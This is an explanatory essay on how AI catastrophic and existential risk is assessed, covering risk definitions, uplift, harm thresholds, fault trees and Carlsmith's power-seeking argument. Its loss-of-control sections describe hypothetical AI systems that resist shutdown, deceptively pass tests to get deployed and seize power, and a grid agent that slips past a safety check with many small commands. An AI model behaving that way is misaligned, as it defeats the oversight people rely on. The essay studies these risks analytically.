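# Assessing catastrophic and existential risks from new AI capabilities: the evidence, the theory and the policies to improve them

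## What an assessment of catastrophic risk has to establish

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause very large harm, or help people to cause it, such as a pandemic started with an engineered virus or a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Assessing these risks means estimating how likely the harm is and how large it would be. AI companies do this when they decide whether to release a new model, and lawmakers in California and the European Union (EU) now expect it of them. EU rules call for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what those methods are.

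In the 1970s, nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of disasters that had never happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor disaster into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them. This method works if you can list in advance the ways a plant can fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which performs many kinds of task in settings its makers did not foresee, so the engineers' method applies less well to AI than their vocabulary does.

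### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An assessor writes the answers as a table with one line per scenario. Each line holds a scenario $s$, its probability $p$ and its damage $x$, and the risk is the whole table:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

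Many engineers use a shorter definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequences. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from a university textbook, gives both definitions. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter one misleading. It assigns the same risk to a danger that kills a thousand people every year and one that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion, because both average a thousand deaths a year, yet no government would prepare for the two in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to plot, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great, and to call the entire curve the risk.

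The disagreement has practical consequences. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that "combination" is the most troublesome part of the definition, because different readings of it can lead to different outcomes.

Any table of scenarios is incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they were worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of, not the ones it listed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has happened so far. This is more reassuring the longer the record is, so it offers very little reassurance about a capability that is a few months old.

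### Capability, risk and harm

In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, meaning a source of danger. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Finding flaws in software is one example. The risk from that capability depends on who can use the model, what they want, and how fast software makers repair the flaws. Realised harm is the damage that people have already suffered, and there may be none.

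Confusing what a model can do with how much additional harm to expect from it matters because companies set in advance the levels at which they will add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares those levels for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's level and stay below Google DeepMind's, even if neither company has made a mistake.

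### Baseline and uplift

People broke into computers and made biological weapons before language models existed, so an assessor has to separate what AI adds from what would have happened anyway. The baseline is the level of risk without AI help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as the risk from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. Uplift is how much AI help raises a risk, or a person's chance of success, above that baseline.

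A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as the number of attempts $N$, times the probability of success $P$, times the harm per success $h$:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h = 100 \times 0.02 \times \$5\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million}$$

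If an AI system raises the success rate from this baseline to 4%, expected harm rises to $20 million a year, of which AI accounts for $10 million. If the system also makes the attack so easy that criminals try it twice as often, expected harm rises to $40 million a year, of which AI accounts for $30 million.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses uplift in attackers' effectiveness as the probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. In the example, this ratio is 2 whether or not the number of attempts also doubles, so it leaves out two thirds of the added harm when attempts do double. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute increase in probability, since a ratio of 2 can describe a rise from one in a million to two in a million or from 20% to 40%.

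*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A trial can find that AI made no difference or that it hindered the people using it.

Some companies instead assess marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable for judging one release, but it is a poor guide to the total risk. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% from its level after the previous release, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each assessment could have described the increase as modest.

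### How bad is "catastrophic"?

There is no agreed answer, and the thresholds in use differ by a factor of millions.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets the lowest threshold for deaths and injuries of those compared here. AGORA's online copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains the definition. In the same year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were preparing a far higher threshold for a Delphi study, which surveys a panel of experts over several rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the study, and MIT FutureTech publishes the severity scale. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts and practised forecasters about AI, used two thresholds in one survey in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting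 Major Risks from AI* describes both.

| Threshold | Harm that counts | How it has to come about |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of a listed kind, to which a model materially contributes |
| LEAP, major harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | An AI-driven event before the end of 2050 |
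| MIT Delphi study, "catastrophic" | Over a million deaths, or $100 billion or more in damage, or a non-physical harm such as global democratic collapse | Any one of 24 AI risks, between 2025 and 2030 |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | An AI-related catastrophe within those five years |
| Extinction | Death of everyone | Any route |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, cites another definition, which starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

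LEAP shows how much the choice of definition matters, since the same panel answered under both of its definitions. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Any of these figures could be called "the probability of an AI catastrophe", so readers can't interpret one without knowing its threshold.

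Another problem is that the MIT scale describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse" but sets the minimum at $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 4% and kept it there for five years, the added losses would reach $100 billion. Experts who went by the dollar figure would have been rating a very different event from those who went by the description.

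Some of the thresholds nest, so that whatever meets a higher one also meets every lower one. Extinction entails the death of a tenth of humanity, which entails over a million deaths, so for the same period and the same causes, each of these outcomes is at most as probable as the next. The definition in California's SB 53 does not fit into this order. A collapse of democracy that killed nobody could be catastrophic on the MIT scale and fall outside SB 53's definition. So could a million deaths spread over many small incidents. Even an enormous cyberattack can fall outside it if a person directed the model throughout, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

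Whether an assessment measures risk per interaction or per year matters as much as the size of the harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* contrasts the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. If the first chance is one in ten million and people use the system a billion times a year, we should expect about a hundred harms a year, even though each interaction is very unlikely to cause one.

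### Where the numbers come from

An assessor has three kinds of evidence to fill in the table. Historical evidence is the record of what has happened, such as accident reports and crime statistics. Experimental evidence comes from tests, such as letting an AI system attack a simulated company network, or comparing novices who have AI help with novices who have only the internet. Expert judgement is what informed people believe, which a survey can turn into numbers.

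Records, experiments and expert judgement each have a weakness. Records are incomplete. The FBI logged $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses for 2024, a small fraction of the worldwide estimate of $500 billion. Experimental results may not hold outside the experiment. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. On expert judgement, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the MIT survey, states that its probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real frequencies.

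The mix of evidence also varies by risk. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, which tend to include the worst harms, the evidence is thinner and consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

To use history, an assessor has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to give a starting estimate. To estimate how often the turbine at a particular power plant would shut down unexpectedly, Kaplan and Garrick combined general engineering knowledge and the plant's own record with the records of plants they considered similar. Similarity is easy enough to judge for turbines, but for an AI system that can help design a virus, the reference class might be past laboratory accidents, past attempts at bioterrorism, or earlier technologies that spread expertise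 to amateurs. Each gives a different starting estimate, and no one can determine from data which class is right.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness. Nobody can tell which face of a fair die will come up, though everyone knows that the chance of a six is one in six. If some of the faces are hidden, the player does not know even that chance. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and looking at the hidden faces would remove it.

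Kaplan and Garrick built the distinction into their definition of risk, although without these two terms. They used "frequency" for how often a scenario would occur if one could repeat the situation many times, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. In their fuller definition the single probability $p_i$ gives way to a curve $p_i(\phi_i)$, which shows how confident the assessor is in each possible frequency $\phi_i$:

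$$R = \{(s_i, p_i(\phi_i), x_i)\}$$

The extra complication is worthwhile because a single figure for next year hides how unsure an assessor is about the annual rate. Suppose one assessor is sure that the chance of some catastrophe is 5.05% a year, while another thinks it is either 0.1% or 10% and considers the two equally likely. Both would put next year's risk at 5.05%, but the first would put the ten-year risk at about 40% and the second at about 33%. A good experiment that settled which rate is correct would move the second assessor's ten-year figure to about 1% or about 65%, so it would be worth paying for.

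Kaplan and Garrick also held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same curves. That standard is hard to meet for AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a deeper kind of ignorance, in which experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them.

### The evidence dilemma

Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, while AI systems become more capable quickly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

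Among the causes that Bengio and colleagues identify, two directly affect the assessor's work. Scientists cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output or predict what a new model will be able to do. Much of what is known about a model, including the results of internal tests, also stays inside the company that built it.

Waiting also helps less when the technology under study keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues' review, released in February 2026, drew on evidence published before December 2025 and listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its examples of language systems. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that by June 12, the US government was ordering a halt to foreign access to two other models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

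## Setting out how harm could come about

Every line of Kaplan and Garrick's table starts with a scenario, so an assessor needs scenarios before estimating anything. "AI could take down the power grid" is too vague to be one. Two experts might both give it a 1% chance while one imagines a hacked control room and the other a faulty software update, and nobody could tell from their answers that they had different events in mind.

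*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a risk scenario as a causal chain of events from one hazard to one concrete harm. A complete scenario also states which conditions must already hold and where a safeguard could break the chain. Here is the worry about the grid in that form. The company that runs a regional grid lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, switch equipment on and off. The agent sends a dangerous command. An automatic check fails to block it, and the region loses power. Engineers take more than a day to restore it.

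The story is fictional and much too simple, but an assessor can use it. The company can test the agent on a simulated grid, look up how often the check has failed, and see how long engineers took to end past blackouts.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a shorter form with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen or other weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it may or may not lead to harm; the same biological skill is useful in medical research. The short form makes it easy to compare risks, but it leaves out the steps between the hazard and the event, which include almost everything an assessor needs to estimate.

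### Fault trees and event trees

According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of two diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree.

A fault tree runs backward from the harm, which engineers call the top event. The assessor asks what would have to happen for the top event to occur, then asks the same about each answer. Under an AND gate, all of the events must happen. Under an OR gate, one is enough. This is a fault tree for the blackout, with made-up probabilities for a single year:

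```
Blackout lasting more than a day
└─ AND
   ├─ The agent sends a dangerous command
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ The agent makes a mistake (10%)
   │     └─ An intruder manipulates the agent (2%)
   ├─ The automatic check fails (5%)
   └─ Engineers need more than a day to restore power (10%)
```

Suppose for now that the events are independent, so that none of them makes another more or less likely. At the OR gate, the chance of at least one cause is one minus the chance of neither:

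$$P(\text{command}) = 1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.02) = 0.118$$

At the AND gate, the assessor multiplies:

$$P(\text{blackout}) = 0.118 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.00059$$

The result is about 0.06% a year, or one long blackout in roughly 1,700 years.

The tree also helps the company decide what to fix. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two. The first is a mistake by the agent, a failed check and a slow repair. The second is the same except that an intruder replaces the agent's mistake. The failed check is in both, so halving the check's failure rate halves the risk, while keeping out every intruder lowers it by only about 15%.

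An event tree starts from a trigger, here the dangerous command, and splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails.

| After the agent sends a dangerous command | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks it | 95% | No blackout |
| The check fails and engineers restore power within a day | 5% × 90% = 4.5% | Short blackout |
| The check fails and engineers need more than a day | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | Long blackout |

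Multiplying the last probability by 0.118, the chance of a dangerous command, gives the same 0.06% as before. But the event tree also shows short blackouts, which are nine times as likely as long ones. The fault tree left them out because the assessor chose long blackouts as the top event.

Engineers often combine event trees and fault trees. For a reactor, an event tree might start with a loss of coolant and follow the accident as each safety system works or fails. Engineers then use a separate fault tree for each system to estimate the probability of failure at its branch.

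Touzet and colleagues show how other tools from older industries could apply to AI. A bow-tie diagram places a fault tree and an event tree on either side of one critical event, which in their example is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. It also shows barriers, such as tests for abnormal behaviour before the event and an internationally coordinated shutdown after it. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a single component and considers how it could fail. Analysts can use system-theoretic process analysis to find harm that comes from poor coordination, even if no component has broken. In the grid, the check might approve a command because a person is supposed to review it, while that person assumes the check has already done so.

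### When nobody can list the failures

Some probabilities in the fault tree are more trustworthy than others. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses power infrastructure as an example of what the older methods do well. An assessor can map the generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network can't be broken down this way, because its developers trained it instead of designing its parts. Further training or a new version can also change its behaviour, so last year's record of the agent's mistakes may in effect describe a different system.

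An agent can also cause harm by a route that is missing from the tree. Suppose the check blocks any command that would shut down more than a tenth of the grid. An agent trying to prevent an overload might send fifteen smaller commands that each pass but together exceed that limit. The assessor can easily add a branch for this afterwards, but the company will already have relied on the tree without it.

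Human attackers adapt as well. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends 100 fraudulent emails that all fail, then uses those failures to design the next one. A model that gives every attempt the same odds of success will understate the chance that one eventually works.

Wisakanto and colleagues still trace causes, but they replace the list of known failures with a systematic search. The assessor goes through four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the expertise it has. Affordances are the tools, permissions and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are the parts of society and nature that could be harmed. For the grid agent, planning is a capability, electrical engineering is domain knowledge, permission to send commands without approval is an affordance, and hospitals belong to an impact domain.

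The assessor then takes one item at a time, holds the rest fixed, and imagines that item at the highest level plausible for the system. For example, if the agent gained permission to control the neighbouring grids too, a single mistake could cut off several regions, and engineers could no longer draw power from those grids. Tests of the agent's skill would not reveal this danger, because its skill would not have changed.

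The method also requires the assessor to consider how a system could cause harm by succeeding at its task as well as by failing. The grid agent might misread a sensor and cause a blackout. It might also cut costs very effectively by running the grid with almost no spare capacity. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competent systems, while standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence.

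After finding a hazard, the assessor traces one path forward from the system and another backward from the harm, and checks whether they meet. The assessor then places each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds of less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Broad bands are easier to defend than an exact figure for something that has never happened.

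A weakness of the summary is that the headline figure for a system is the highest risk level of any scenario, so a system with one scenario at that level gets the same figure as a system with fifty. To see the difference, a reader has to consult a separate table that counts the scenarios in each band.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes substantial resources, depends on expert judgement, and cannot fully deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Assessors may also fixate on the examples it supplies. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many risks roughly rather than a few precisely. This seems reasonable for a new technology, but the tool was in early user testing when they published, and they left it to future studies to measure how many hazards assessors find with it.

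### An argument for loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. This has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so the scenario itself comes from argument rather than from past cases like the blackouts a grid company can study.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one such argument into six premises. The argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that makes plans and understands the world would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and influence, and to keep people from switching it off, even if its developers never intended this. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

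The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

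| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
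| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may prompt a response first |
| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future |

Much of the disagreement will probably be about the third premise. Current methods select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but developers don't directly control or understand the goals behind that behaviour. A system could behave well in tests because it has the goals its developers intended, or because being deployed would help it achieve different goals. Carlsmith still put the probability of this premise below 50%. Such deception requires that the system has long-term goals,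 that it benefits from being deployed, and that testers fail to notice. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in systems that do not deceive. However, he thought companies might knowingly deploy a system they had doubts about because it was profitable or because a competitor was about to deploy one.

Carlsmith presented the 5% as a rough personal judgement that varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. He got about 1% using low estimates for the premises and about 40% using high ones. In a May 2022 note, he raised the overall estimate to over 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

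Moderate increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to double the total. Someone who became certain of the first two premises and left the other four unchanged would get 9.9%. The six separate probabilities are therefore more informative than the total, because they show where two people disagree.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps the premises to related claims, some of them narrower. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim on existing systems, but testing the fifth premise directly would risk the catastrophe.

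### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a related disaster. Its top event is a global catastrophe in which a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people in every respect, seizes control. They considered only systems that reach this level through repeated self-improvement, starting from what they call a seed AI. Six conditions must all hold:

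- superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- people build the seed AI;
- containment fails, so the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

An AND gate joins the six events, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Further down the tree, Barrett and Baum distinguish three kinds of attempt to give an AI safe goals. Each can fail in five ways, such as through mistaken theory or faulty implementation, and in two periods, before and during self-improvement. This gives 30 possible failures for safe goals alone. Many branches also have a catch-all entry for causes that the literature had not described.

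The tree has no probabilities because Barrett and Baum considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In two places they did not know whether to draw an AND gate or an OR gate, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the safety measures that developers build in before launch with those they take while the system improves itself. If good training during self-improvement can make up for a flawed design, the system's goals become unsafe only when both sets of measures fail, and the gate is an AND. If both sets are essential, the failure of either makes the goals unsafe, and the gate is an OR.

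Suppose each of the two kinds of measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. The probability that the goals become unsafe is then 9% if both kinds must fail (an AND gate) and 51% if one failure is enough (an OR gate). Measuring the 30% more precisely would do little to close this gap, because it comes from not knowing which gate describes how safety works.

Carlsmith's argument allows that many AI systems could jointly disempower humanity, and it does not require AI to improve itself or one system to dominate the world. A catastrophe could therefore satisfy all six of his premises and still fall outside Barrett and Baum's tree.

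### How multiplied steps mislead

The blackout calculation assumed that the failures were independent. If an intruder skilled enough to manipulate the agent can usually disable the check as well, the check might fail in 80% of intrusions instead of 5%. The chance of a long blackout would then rise from 0.06% to about 0.21% a year. Intruders would account for about three quarters of the risk instead of less than a fifth, which would change how the company should spend its money. The four probabilities in the original tree were correct, but the tree left out a cause that two of the failures shared.

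Shared causes are likely to be common in AI. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an AI model that is good at creating malware and probably also good at helping it escape detection, since capabilities tend to improve together. Most current risk models still assume that their parameters are independent. Accounting for correlations is tedious because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

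Carlsmith's calculation avoids this assumption because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. But he warned that people find it hard to fully imagine that those premises have come true. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then testing has failed and warnings have not worked. Someone who estimates the probability of the fifth premise with today's world in mind will probably put it too low.

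The number of steps matters too, because small errors at each step compound. Suppose an assessor is reluctant to sound certain and writes 80% for each step where the evidence supports 90%. Over six steps the product is 26% instead of 53%, which halves the estimated risk. Over ten steps it is 11% instead of 35%. Overconfidence compounds in the same way. Experts and forecasters differ on the separate question of how much weight a long theoretical argument deserves.

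As a check, Carlsmith also wrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to the six premises and had adjusted his numbers to be consistent. Shortening an argument also has a drawback, since a single broad premise can hide several conditions that must all hold.

Some routes to harm don't form a chain. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that complex systems can fail through feedback even if each part works as intended. The grid could fail this way. As the agent takes over more work, engineers get less practice, so the company relies on the agent more, which reduces their practice further. No single event is a failure, but the chance of a slow repair, now 10%, rises each year, and a fault tree drawn today shows only the present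 value.

### Missing theory

Better data would improve many of these estimates, but others depend on questions with no accepted theory, so an assessor does not know which way to extrapolate.

Carlsmith's third premise depends heavily on how goals generalise, meaning whether what a system learned to pursue in training carries over to new situations. Barrett and Baum describe a dispute between researchers who would teach a system safe goals through reward and punishment as it grows and others who doubt that the lessons would hold outside the training environment. An experiment could train systems not to resist shutdown in one kind of task, then place them in very different tasks where resisting would help. If the good behaviour carried over, and carried over better in more capable systems, the third premise would become less likely. The result would mean little if the systems could tell they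 were being tested, because a deceptive system would then behave well too.

Nor is there a theory of how fast capabilities compound once AI systems help to design their successors. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The total time for any number of improvements then stays below

$$\frac{12}{1 - 0.8} = 60 \text{ months}$$

so on paper, progress becomes unlimited within five years. If each improvement takes 25% longer than the last, there is no such limit and progress slows down. Physical constraints would intervene in the first case, but the difference still matters for risk. Barrett and Baum point out that a slow rise leaves people time to intervene and a fast one does not. The relevant observation is how much time, labour and computing power successive improvements of similar size require as AI does more of the research.

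We also don't know whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A system that finds software flaws can help criminals exploit them and companies repair them, so better AI could raise or lower the 2% chance of an intrusion in the blackout tree. Researchers could compare how quickly owners repair the flaws that AI finds with how quickly attackers exploit them, and track how the gap changes as models improve. The results for software might not apply to biology, where defenders have to manufacture and deliver vaccines.

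The theory of how societies recover may be the least developed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate catastrophic from existential risk by whether humanity can recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. Grey and Segerie cite work suggesting that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely.

History of this kind is relevant to an engineered pandemic, but much less so to loss of control, because an AI system, unlike a plague, could plan to prevent the survivors from rebuilding. A more relevant test for loss of control would be how quickly companies and governments notice when a widely used AI system misbehaves, and whether they manage to withdraw it while many people still depend on it.

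### The scenarios left out

Even with all of this theory, the list of scenarios would be incomplete. Carlsmith says his estimate is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or systems that lack one of the three APS properties might still seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

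Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on thought that many current methods tend to underestimate the total risk because they model only a few scenarios out of a vast number. There is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough, and coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack methods.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the probabilities of the listed scenarios are not overstated. If an assessor overstates them by a factor of ten, the estimate may exceed the true total, even if many scenarios are missing.

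Comparing two lists of scenarios drawn up separately gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing from both. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's scenarios. If it has also found two thirds of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total, and five are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For AI, the estimate would probably be too low, because teams that have read the same papers will think of the same scenarios. It also would not show how probable or harmful the missing scenarios are.

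A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues explain that people writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence that would support this claim, whereas people building a risk model look for ways harm could occur. A persuasive safety case can therefore leave plausible failures unexamined. Touzet and colleagues recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases, but the safety case would then miss any failure that the risk model missed.

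How much an incomplete list matters depends on the decision. The grid company can use its tree to decide that the automatic check needs work, because a better check would help regardless of what the tree leaves out. It is harder to use the tree to show that the system is safe enough. If a regulator allowed a 0.1% chance of a long blackout each year, the system would appear to pass with the original estimate of 0.06%, but one missing scenario with a probability of 0.05% would put it over the limit.

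## Why past events say little

The grid company can look up how often its automatic check has failed, but there is no such record for AI killing a million people, because it has never happened. The absence of a catastrophe is still evidence, and an assessor can calculate how strong it is.

### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so people have used chatbots on a large scale for about four years. In that time, no AI-caused event has killed over a million people, the MIT Delphi study's threshold for deaths. Suppose such catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of none in $t$ years is then

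$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The higher the rate, the luckier we would have to be to get four quiet years. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-4\lambda}$ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that passes:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{4} \approx \frac{3}{4} \text{ of a catastrophe per year}$$

At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is $1 - e^{-0.75}$, or about 53%. So the record alone can't rule out a 50% chance each year that AI kills a million people. The 53% is the upper limit of what the record allows, not a sensible estimate of the risk, and the lower limit is zero. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

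The earlier assessor, who thought the yearly chance of some catastrophe was equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, would learn little from four years without one. Those years would lower the probability of the 10% rate only from 50% to about 40%, whereas forty such years would lower it to about 1.5%.

Even the 53% limit assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes this fast. Jackson and colleagues point out that continuous improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm. If the rate doubles every year, four years without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate of up to 3.2 catastrophes in the fifth year, or up to a 96% chance of at least one. And if the danger comes from a capability that models acquired last month, the relevant record is only one month long. The rate could also fall as safeguards improve, and then the old record would make AI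 look more dangerous than it is.

### The anthropic shadow

Extinction poses a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate such risks from the past will systematically underestimate them. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the AI company.)

In one example, a disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption in a given period. The other 50 have one, and people survive on only 5 of them. Of the 55 planets where people are still alive to study the rocks, 5 show an eruption. That is 1 in 11, and the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

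Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose people have survived eleven periods, find exactly one eruption in their past, and want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among populations that survive that long, a history with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as common if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the anthropic shadow. But surviving eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Overall, the evidence favours 1 in 11, the frequency they observed, by about 70 to 1.

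The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net learns nothing about small fish from failing to catch any, and survivors may seem to be in the same position, since they could never have found an extinction in their past. Thomas replies that the mesh size usually has nothing to do with which fish live in the pond, whereas survival depends heavily on how often eruptions happen. A Martian who watched Earth from safety could learn something from our survival, and Thomas thinks people on Earth should draw the same conclusion because they have almost the same evidence.

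Thomas seems to have the better argument, but it matters less for AI than for volcanoes. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years. By Thomas's account, that record supports an annual natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a million times more strongly than one of about one in 14,000. AI systems like today's have existed for only the last four of those years. Survivors can count those four years as evidence if Thomas is right, but the years support only the weak limit of 53%. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, they can't support even that limit for extinction.

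### Databases of smaller harms

AI has already caused many smaller harms, and several organisations record them. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes "harms or near harms" from the use of AI in the real world. Members of the public submit reports and editors process them. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached Incident 1828.

A count of incidents is a poor measure of harm, because every incident counts once, however severe it is. For May to July, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both an AI system that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona and an alleged role for AI targeting in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school.

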